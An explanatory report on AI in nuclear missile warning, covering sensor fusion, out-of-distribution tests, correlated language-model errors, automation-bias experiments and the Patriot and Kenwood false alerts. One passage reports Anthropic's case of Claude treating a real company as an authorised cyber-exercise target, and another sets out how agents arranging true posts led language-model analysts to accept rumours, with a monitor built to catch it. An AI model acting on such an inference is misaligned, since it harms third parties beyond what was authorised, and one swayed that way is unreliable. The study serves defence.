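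The best official evidence on AI in sensor fusion concerns plans. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising nuclear command and communications. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, he meant data processing, sharing information with allies and decision support, with humans keeping the final say over nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues assume that warning systems will use AI fusion to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. They also think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic are working with US nuclear laboratories. That work covers research and model evaluation, so it is weak evidence about missile warning. Chinese researchers have also proposed fusion software, but its military use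 is equally unclear.

The clearest example of a false report from AI-assisted analysis comes from military intelligence rather than missile warning. In spring 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command used AI to identify the cargo of a ship from China near the Middle East. Truthout's *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relaying a CNN report, says that the AI wrongly identified parts for a nuclear weapon. Aircraft deployed and forces prepared to board the ship before anyone found the mistake. The claim that this "almost started a war" comes from an unnamed source and is hard to assess. The incident shows that a false report can prompt military action when it looks like ordinary intelligence. There is no comparable public evidence that language models help decide whether a missile alert is real.

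### How an out-of-distribution test works

A learned detector is most reliable on inputs that resemble the examples engineers trained it on. An input unlike those examples is called out-of-distribution, and a test for such inputs scores how far each one lies from the training data. One common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Here x is the list of measurements for the new input, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance matrix of the same measurements in the training data. With a single measurement, the formula works like the gate in radar tracking, except that it compares the input with the training data rather than with a prediction from the last few scans.

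Suppose engineers train a detector on infrared recordings of past launches. The rocket motors burned for 180 seconds on average, with a typical spread of 20 seconds. Their average brightness was 50 units, with a spread of 10. If the two measurements vary independently, then

D² = [(burn time − 180)/20]² + [(brightness − 50)/10]²

If the measurements also follow a normal distribution, about 99 per cent of inputs like the training data will score below 9.21, so the engineers use that as the limit.

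| Input | Burn time (seconds) | Brightness | D² | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test launch | 190 | 45 | 0.5 | Familiar |
| Large fire | 600 | 40 | 442 | Unusual |
| Real attack with a new, fast-burning missile | 100 | 65 | 18.3 | Unusual |
| Old recording that a computer replays as live data | 182 | 51 | 0.02 | Familiar |

The test correctly flags the fire, but it also flags the real attack and passes the replayed recording. The recording gets the lowest score in the table because it is so close to the average past launch. The test measures resemblance to past launches, and a false signal can resemble them more closely than a real attack does.

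The covariance matrix lets the test catch unusual combinations of measurements as well as unusual values. Suppose that rockets with longer burns tend to be brighter, with a correlation of 0.8. A burn of 210 seconds and a brightness of 35 are each within the normal range. The pair would score 4.5 if the measurements were independent, but with the correlation it scores 22.5, so the test flags it. The test can therefore expose a clumsy forgery, but not one that copies the usual relationship between the measurements.

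Engineers often apply the test to a neural network's internal features, because raw images contain too many numbers to compare usefully. The test then cannot detect anything the network has discarded. If a network learned to separate plumes from fires without using the position of the sun, a sunlit cloud and a plume might produce nearly identical features.

An unusual score should prompt someone to look more closely. If software used the score to suppress alerts, a new type of missile would be harder to detect than an old one.

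### What calibration adds

Many detectors also report a probability. A detector is calibrated if these probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 90 of every 100 cases scored at 90 per cent are real. Calibration describes a large group of cases, and an out-of-distribution test compares one input with the training data, so neither directly checks whether the missile in a particular alert exists.

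Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose engineers test a detector on equal numbers of launches and harmless events, and its score of 99 per cent for an input is well calibrated. Because the mix is equal, that score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. With a prior of one in a million, the probability of an attack is then only about one in 10,000, as in the first Bayes example. Engineers can correct for the different prior only if they have a reasonable estimate of it.

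Calibration tests can also miss a shared cause of false alerts if that cause is rare. If sunlight on clouds accounts for one in every 10,000 test cases, the detector could score every sunlight case at 99 per cent and still look well calibrated overall. In operation, those cases might make up most of the convincing false alerts.

### Training a detector without real attacks

No one has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to train detectors on substitutes. Test launches and space launches supply real sensor data, but usually show one rocket at a time from a known site. Simulations can show hundreds of missiles, bad weather and failing sensors. They are also a good way to teach a detector to reject false signals that engineers already understand, such as reflections from high cloud.

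A detector trained on simulations may learn the designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack and how the sensors would respond, or accidental features of the simulation such as unrealistically regular noise. It can then score well on new scenarios from the same simulator without having learned to recognise a real attack.

Simulated training data are particularly risky when the false alert is itself a simulation. In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack fed NORAD's live displays. A modern detector trained on scenarios from the same software would probably classify such data as an attack with high confidence, and an out-of-distribution test would not flag the data as unusual. A real attack, with its own noise, failures and surprises, could score as more unusual than the exercise. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing the detector on data from a different simulator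 and on real launches held back from training. They must still distinguish an exercise from an attack by checking where the data came from rather than relying on the detector, which they have trained to treat the two alike.

Engineers of earthquake warning systems have an advantage here because they can train and test on many real earthquakes, but they still have few examples of several stations failing together.

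### Why repeated answers are weak evidence

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question differently each time. Many error checks therefore ask the question repeatedly and accept an answer that keeps coming back. Repetition shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95 per cent of the time, eight attempts will all give that answer about 66 per cent of the time. The attempts don't influence one another, but they share a common cause, which is whatever led the model to the wrong answer.

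In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated each question a model had answered wrongly 15 more times, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. The questions covered science and general knowledge, and the models came from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which repetition cannot catch, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

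Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors on four models with between 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. A widely used method that measures how much answers vary in meaning scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The drop is expected because the method relies on disagreement between answers, which self-consistent errors lack.

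The reliability of a unanimous vote depends heavily on the task. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the first vote was unanimous for 746 questions and wrong for 100 of those, or 13.4 per cent. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79 per cent of unanimous votes were wrong. Someone who saw only the votes could not tell which error rate applied.

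Averaging over easy and hard questions hides consistent errors. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports wrong-consensus shares of 42 to 60 per cent in four tests of repeated sampling on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A simulation that gave every question the same average difficulty predicted at most 0.6 per cent in three of the tests and 8.8 per cent in the fourth. Some questions are hard for nearly every sample, just as some inputs caused several of the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment to fail. A missile detector with a low average error rate could likewise fail every time on one rare kind of reflection.

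### Whether different models make different mistakes

Asking a different model is a better check than asking the same one again, but different models also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

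More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used language models as judges that picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies, and each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on the main dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time would both be wrong on 0.64 per cent of items. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5 per cent of items, so when one judge is wrong, the other usually is too.

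A simple formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five smaller models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 in a different task, so its nine judges were worth about 2.2 and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The formula describes how precisely an average vote measures something. It does not give the probability that every judge raises the same false alarm, which depends on the rare occasions when all of them fail.

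*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related limit on the accuracy of majority votes. In its model, a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the question, affects every voter. If each voter is right 90 per cent of the time and the hidden factor gives the voters' underlying scores a correlation of 0.5, the majority will be wrong about 3.5 per cent of the time, even with infinitely many voters.

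A majority vote can be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

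Other evidence supports using several models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement across different models can check reasoning better than specialised models trained to score each step, provided the panel's errors are sufficiently different. Tan and colleagues found that when one Qwen model made self-consistent errors, a larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 per cent of those questions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent reported by Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong and offered just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and required it to repeat the same mistake every time.

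These experiments used written questions, so their error rates do not carry over to infrared or radar classifiers. But the experiments show that coming from different companies is poor evidence that two models err independently. An engineer would have to measure how often two warning classifiers fail on the same false signals.

### When several agents read the same feed

Independence can also fail because the models read the same material. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated social media in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours from six real events, including the 2014 siege of a Sydney café. Software agents built on GPT-4.1-mini selected true statements about each event and arranged them into posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact.

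Fourteen models acted as analysts, including GPT-4.1-mini itself. Each first reported its conclusions from the feed without knowing the rumour, then judged whether the feed supported the rumour. In the Sydney case, the posts mentioned hostages visible through the windows and a count of 13 people. Most of the analysts accepted the rumour that there were 13 hostages, although the posts did not establish that everyone counted was a hostage.

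Overall, twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours. Hu and colleagues then tried two ways of catching the errors. When five runs of the analyst voted, the majority accepted 59.6 to 75.0 per cent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When a separate language model acted as judge, it accepted 57.7 to 69.5 per cent. Neither method added new evidence, because the five runs had drawn the same unsupported connection from one feed, and the judge was given that feed and the five reports arguing for the connection.

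These rates describe deliberate manipulation, not everyday mistakes. On one event, the full procedure achieved 77.0 per cent acceptance, compared with 26.8 per cent for a single agent with one prompt. The analysts were fairly old or small models, and the judge had only 14 billion parameters, so today's best models might do better. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than known to be false, so accepting one was unjustified but not always wrong. The analysts also had no independent source to consult, and the main experiment did not offer them "uncertain" as an answer.

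An officer with a radar display has very different evidence from a model reading social media. A language model that summarises intelligence before or during an alert is a closer parallel. It might correctly report that submarines have left port, that a command post has changed its radio traffic and that a sensor has detected heat, but wrongly conclude that all three are preparations for one attack. Checking each reported fact would not catch this error.

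### Remedies and their costs

Systems that use AI should meet two further requirements when they keep a separate output for each type of sensor, as recommended earlier. Each output should have its own out-of-distribution score, because a combined score can hide one very unusual input among several ordinary ones. Any language model that summarises the outputs should leave the originals visible, because a summary alone would merge them again. Separate outputs do not help if both classifiers learned from the same faulty simulation or if test data enter both channels.

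Traceable evidence helps people identify claims that a model has added. Each statement in a summary would link to a sensor record or intelligence report, and the software would mark statements that the model inferred. In the Chinese ship case, an officer could have asked which record showed the nuclear parts. Hu and colleagues mention a more troubling case, reported by Anthropic, in which its model Claude inferred that a real company was part of an authorised cyber exercise. The company's name resembled that of the fictional target, and its systems could be reached from the exercise network. A trace would have shown that no document authorised an attack on the company. However, a source can be false even when the trace to it is flawless, as with a replayed sensor recording.

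Hu and colleagues built a simple version of this check. A monitor looked for any single post that established the claim, and warned the analyst if the feed promoted the claim without one. The analyst could then answer "uncertain". Across four models, this improved decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The experiment changed the warning and the available answers together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The monitor also found a directly supporting post for only 39 per cent of the true claims in the original material. It examined posts one at a time, so it could miss a conclusion that followed from several together. That would be a serious fault in missile warning, where a faint plume and a faint radar echo may establish an attack only in combination.

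Training models on different data should reduce the mistakes they share, but engineers need to check that it has. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models wrote by testing how well a compression program could exploit similarities between their responses. They compared the results with the models' shared errors on ten sets of questions. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs shared errors more often than chance would predict. The association was modest once they allowed for other factors.

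Variety can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the main dataset the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0 per cent. In a warning system, it may be worth accepting a slightly less accurate second classifier if it fails on different signals, but only if officers see its result separately rather than averaged with the first.

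Abstention means that the software declines to give a verdict when its evidence is poor. Wang and colleagues tested a way to abstain even when all eight answers agree. They checked whether the reasons behind the answers supported one another, then retrieved evidence against the answer and asked the model again. Wrong unanimous answers changed 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 per cent for correct ones. This is useful evidence, although most wrong answers did not change.

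The abstention rule answered about 55 per cent of the unanimous MedQA questions and lowered the error rate from 13.4 to 9.0 per cent. These averages imply that it withheld a little over 60 per cent of the wrong answers and about 40 per cent of the right ones. Its statistical guarantee was only that the error rate would stay below 15 per cent. The guarantee also assumed that new questions came from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, which would not be true of an unprecedented attack.

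When a medical system abstains from answering a question, it can pass the question to a doctor. Missile-warning software would have to pass the case to an officer who has only minutes to decide, along with its reason for abstaining and the separate sensor data. If the software treated abstention as "no attack", it could hide a real attack.

### Whether AI would reduce false alarms

The case for AI rests partly on the mistakes the existing system already makes. In the Federation of American Scientists collection, Long argues that AI could assess attacks faster by comparing sensor data with records of past launches. He accepts that it could cause a false alarm, but thinks the risk is "likely modest" compared with that of the present semi-automated process. Agahi also thinks AI could improve how a warning system processes, verifies and presents information. A classifier trained to recognize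 sunlit clouds might have rejected the Soviet alert of 1983 within seconds.

Long's comparison is plausible but hard to test, since neither false-alarm rate is public. The software's benefit also depends on which false alarms it removes. In the earlier example of three sensors with a common cause, ordinary errors accounted for only about one in 100 joint false alarms, so software that eliminated all those errors would barely reduce consistent false alerts. To reduce them substantially, the software would have to recognise the common cause, which usually means that someone thought to include it in the training data.

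AI could also save only a limited amount of time. Postol thought radar crews would need about a minute for tracking. If software did this instantly, leaders facing an intercontinental attack would have seven to eleven minutes to decide after radar detection instead of six to ten. The extra minute would be more valuable in an attack by submarine-launched missiles, when leaders might have three minutes or less. Software could not shorten the time an intercontinental missile takes to rise above the radar's horizon.

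Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting disagreed about the balance of AI's benefits and risks. They thought AI could improve the analysis of surveillance data, but that using it to combine data from early-warning sites might make accidental errors more likely. One panellist defended delay because slower communication gives people a chance to calm a crisis. A minute saved by AI would make the decision safer if leaders used it to telephone a sensor site, but the gain would disappear if commanders shortened the procedure by a minute instead. The participants also described current models as very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes them hard to certify. They recommended testing the software together with the people who use it.

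Long also suggests feeding intelligence about an enemy's nuclear readiness or patrol patterns into the assessment. This could make the assessment more accurate, but it would also let a mistake in the intelligence change how the software interprets a sensor alert. In the earlier example, raising the prior from one in a million to one in 1,000 raised the probability of an attack after a three-sensor alarm from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. A language model that wrongly connected a few true reports about submarines could cause such a change without any sensor giving a different reading. If the software then showed officers only the final 91 per cent, they could not tell that the intelligence summary had raised it from 1 per cent. They would need to see the sensor evidence and the assumed prior separately, and to know which reports the prior came from.

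## What a human assessor adds

Showing officers the separate evidence helps only if they have the time, knowledge and authority to act on it. In terms of evidence, the person between an alert and the response is one more check, although governments often describe that person as the last safeguard. As with a second radar, the value of this check depends on how often the person would confirm an attack when there is none.

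### When a person is an independent check

Some officers can see each sensor's data, telephone the sites and reject an alert on their own authority. The officers who dismissed NORAD's false displays in 1979 and 1980 were in roughly this position, because they also received data directly from the sensors. Other officers see only the fusion software's overall assessment and must approve or reject it before a deadline. They have little information beyond what the software used, so their approval adds little to its assessment.

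In the earlier example of three sensors with a common cause, the probability of an attack is about 1 per cent when all three alarm. Suppose an officer approves 99 of every 100 real alerts. If the officer can telephone the sites and therefore approves only one of every 100 false alerts, approval has a likelihood ratio of 99 and raises the probability to about 50 per cent. If the officer sees only the fused verdict and approves 90 of every 100 false alerts, the ratio is 1.1 and the probability stays at about 1 per cent.

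Those rates must describe the false alerts that reach the officer, and in the example a common cause produces 99 of every 100 joint false alarms. An officer might reject nearly all ordinary false alarms and still approve most of the consistent ones. General scepticism does not solve this, because if an officer rejects 30 per cent of all alerts, real or false, approval has a likelihood ratio of one and the officer misses 30 per cent of real attacks.

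Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert, which researchers call an error of commission, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert, which they call an error of omission. Alarm fatigue, by contrast, leads people to dismiss a true alert after many false ones.

Trusting an alarm less after many false ones is reasonable, and Bayes' rule requires it. It becomes fatigue when people stop looking for evidence that a new alert is different. NORAD's thousands of routine conferences in 1979 and 1980 could easily have caused such fatigue. The same officer could accept a vivid false alert as real and, on another occasion, dismiss a real attack because its signals were faint.

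### Experiments with AI advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant judged from pictures whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

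People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Harder pictures raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Participants who got all five practice aircraft right changed 18 per cent of their answers, while those who got none right changed over 25 per cent.

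These figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they made mistakes. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison of right and wrong advice covers only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the answer.

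| Measure | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also responded to how well tested the adviser was, changing 8.5 per cent of their answers when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The public changed almost the same share in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

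Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores and AI background. But the cadets took part three years after the public, when AI tools were much more familiar, and people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways.

The last row probably overstates how often people distrust a correct algorithm. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, so the participant had no reason to change it. If so, the rates for wrong advice understate how often people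 abandon a right answer, because they include participants who were already wrong.

### How far the results apply to warning crews

Unlike these participants, a warning crew has more than ten seconds, can consult colleagues and call sensor sites, and knows the equipment. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do such a task and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. The cadets' results count against that argument, but they do not show how experienced officers would perform, because cadets have not yet served in a warning centre.

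Crews may also be more prone to automation bias than the participants were, because a good warning system is rarely wrong and the experimenters' advice often was. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

The biggest difference between the experiments and a consistent false alert is the evidence available. In the easier rounds, anyone who looked carefully could see that bad advice was wrong, so the experiments test whether people use contrary evidence when they have it. The display for a consistent false alert may contain no contrary evidence, so even a crew with no automation bias could still approve the alert.

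Crises also put assessors under social pressure. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI inputs. Participants trusted the AI when it supported their existing views and dismissed it when it did not, and confident speakers often influenced decisions more than the data did. The workshop had no control group, so it gives no effect sizes. If officers behave the same way, those who already expect an attack will count that expectation twice, once in their prior estimate of the risk and again by scrutinising the alert less. Several officers in one room may also provide little more independent judgement than the most confident of them would alone.

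### The British Tornado, March 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, provides the clearest record of trained crews accepting false classifications in combat. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Secretary, reviewed three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriots during the invasion of Iraq. In two of them, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In the third, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an Iraqi one.

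The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the error arose.

The computer compared each object's flight path and other characteristics with criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many types available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met them when it began to descend. The radar had detected a real aircraft, but the computer misclassified it as a missile.

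One of the criteria was that the aircraft had not answered an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a coded radio query that military aircraft are equipped to answer automatically. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had passed a check before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight. The British inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some such failures gave the airmen no warning. A second, unencrypted IFF mode might have identified the plane, but the missile battery had not loaded the codes for it.

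The Patriot crew's screen showed a plane as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The plane did not reply to an IFF query, which looked like confirmation. But the computer had already classified it as a missile partly because it gave no reply, so the crew were counting the same evidence twice.

The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not have a wider view of the airspace. The British inquiry thought this view would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

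Simply waiting might also have exposed the error, because the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal called the operators newly trained and the Ministry of Defence called them fully trained, though both descriptions could be accurate. According to the ministry, the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq or recognising false alarms.

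*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry also concluded that the crew had complied with the rules, and it listed those rules among the contributory factors. In assessing automation bias, obeying an instruction to trust a machine is a different fault from trusting it against the evidence. Kahn and colleagues also make this distinction, and they attribute the mistake to the organisation rather than the operator if procedures demand too much trust.

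### The American F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, as it flew back to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. This time the system had classified the plane as a ballistic missile.

More than one crew accepted the error. According to a Washington Post report on Central Command's findings, held in the AI Incident Database, one battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence headquarters, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. In all, two batteries misidentified the jet, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The investigators also found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details.

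The headquarters was working at least partly from a battery's report, so its agreement with the two batteries was not fully independent confirmation. Batteries of the same type share a radar design and software, so the two batteries' errors may have had a common cause. Nobody outside the investigation can tell, because no official public account explains why both made the same mistake. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

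In *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) offered a possible explanation. He reported that Patriots had produced hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, which would suggest a recurring fault. His account needs some caution, however, because he also reported that the Tornado had appeared as a ballistic missile, which contradicts the British inquiry.

### Whether more control would have helped

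The Defense Science Board thought the way the Patriot operated suited a heavy missile attack, in which people could not examine every target. The system was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. In Iraq, they had to pick out nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Silence from an IFF was weak evidence of an enemy because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. If the system failed to get an answer from 1 per cent of friendly flights, there would be 410 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so about 98 per cent of silent tracks would be friendly. The failure rate is invented, but the board said the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

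Operators were not well prepared to make up for this. A Patriot's control station displayed the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking the surrounding airspace had "atrophied".

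The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. However, an operator with more control can also hesitate over a real missile, and the automatic approach had worked well against those. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. More control alone would not have saved the Tornado either, because the Patriot crew did make the decision to fire. The crew first needed the missing IFF codes and a working data link.

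Better-equipped crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic, and describes how an attack by drones and cruise missiles had strained crews and equipment.

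### The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

A correct human judgement may not stop the response either. On 20 October 2025, AI software that looks for guns in security-camera video flagged a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding an empty crisp packet. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that police handcuffed and searched him although safety officials had already determined there was no weapon. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said that about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed guns at him.

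The school system's timeline, in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, shows where the safeguard failed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software, Omnilert, sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Three safety officials, one of them from the police, review and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
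| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. But the software also sent alerts and cancellations to other staff, who were supposed to treat them as information only. Eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal passed on the alert by telephone, outside the reviewers' system. Police were then responding to a person's report of a weapon, which probably seemed more credible than a software alert that people had already rejected. NORAD had a similar problem in June 1980, when an airborne command post took off after the commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

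Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that the student's hand movement, rather than the packet, had triggered the alert. The inspector general found no bias in the system and called for more training in its use, according to The Baltimore Banner. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) and the county police had already reviewed their responses and promised further steps to make sure staff understood the procedures. Training may help, but it would be more dependable to send every cancellation to everyone who received the alert and to have police check the alert's current status before they set out.

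### Is human control a sufficient safeguard?

The argument that it is sufficient depends on four premises:

1. A person assesses every alert before anyone uses force.
2. That person has enough time and information to recognise a false alert.
3. That person weighs the evidence instead of deferring to the machine.
4. If that person rejects the alert, the response stops.

If all four are true, a false alert cannot lead to the use of force. A rule can guarantee only one of the four, that a person makes the decision.

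An obvious objection to the claim about time is that the operators in the Tornado case had only a minute to decide. Defenders of human control can reply that a nuclear decision is different, because a country with missiles on submarines need not launch before the warheads land, and that American officers recognised the errors of 1979 and 1980 within minutes. This reply is good if leaders are willing to wait, but leaders determined to launch on warning have at most ten minutes after radar confirmation.

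Extra time helps only if the assessor can use it to get information that does not share the error. In 1979, officers could check the sensors through direct links, but in 1983 Petrov had to rely partly on general knowledge. Commanders can provide separate links, which is probably the best way to make human assessment work. However, the protection comes from the link as much as from the person, and an officer without one has little besides general knowledge with which to identify a consistent false alert.

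The West Point results are some evidence that training can reduce deference to machines, but choosing the exercises is difficult. If every exercise presents an attack, crews learn to believe the display. Instructors can include consistent false alerts, but too many would encourage crews to distrust the display even when it is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example of that error, saying its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

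Kenwood is a counterexample to the claim about authority. Designers can fix that problem more easily than the others by making every cancellation reach everyone who might act. Letting one person's rejection stop everything is risky, though, because a mistaken rejection could block warning of a real attack. It would be safer to let one officer halt the use of weapons while others continue to protect leaders, alert crews and check the sensors.

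Defenders of human assessment argue that removing people would be worse. They are right about the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, because a machine acting only on NORAD's displays would have had no basis for rejecting them. Human judgement is therefore necessary, at least with systems like those, but it is not sufficient, because people have assessed alerts well when they had separate evidence and poorly when they had only the machine's conclusion.

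### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the affirmation in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement was political and had no means of verification.

The statement covers the final decision but not the warning process that leads to it. Either country could let software detect missiles, combine the data and declare an attack, as long as a person then decided whether to launch. It would still comply if its president had only six minutes to decide and a single combined verdict to go on. The statement also does not apply to conventional weapons such as the Patriot.

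The U.S. Defense Department had made a somewhat broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. "Informing" could reasonably include missile warning, but the review did not specify what evidence the human must see or how long they must have to examine it.

Neither government appears to have withdrawn the 2024 statement. General Cotton's testimony to Congress in March 2025, after the change of administration, was consistent with it. China has said less in public about how it would apply the principle.

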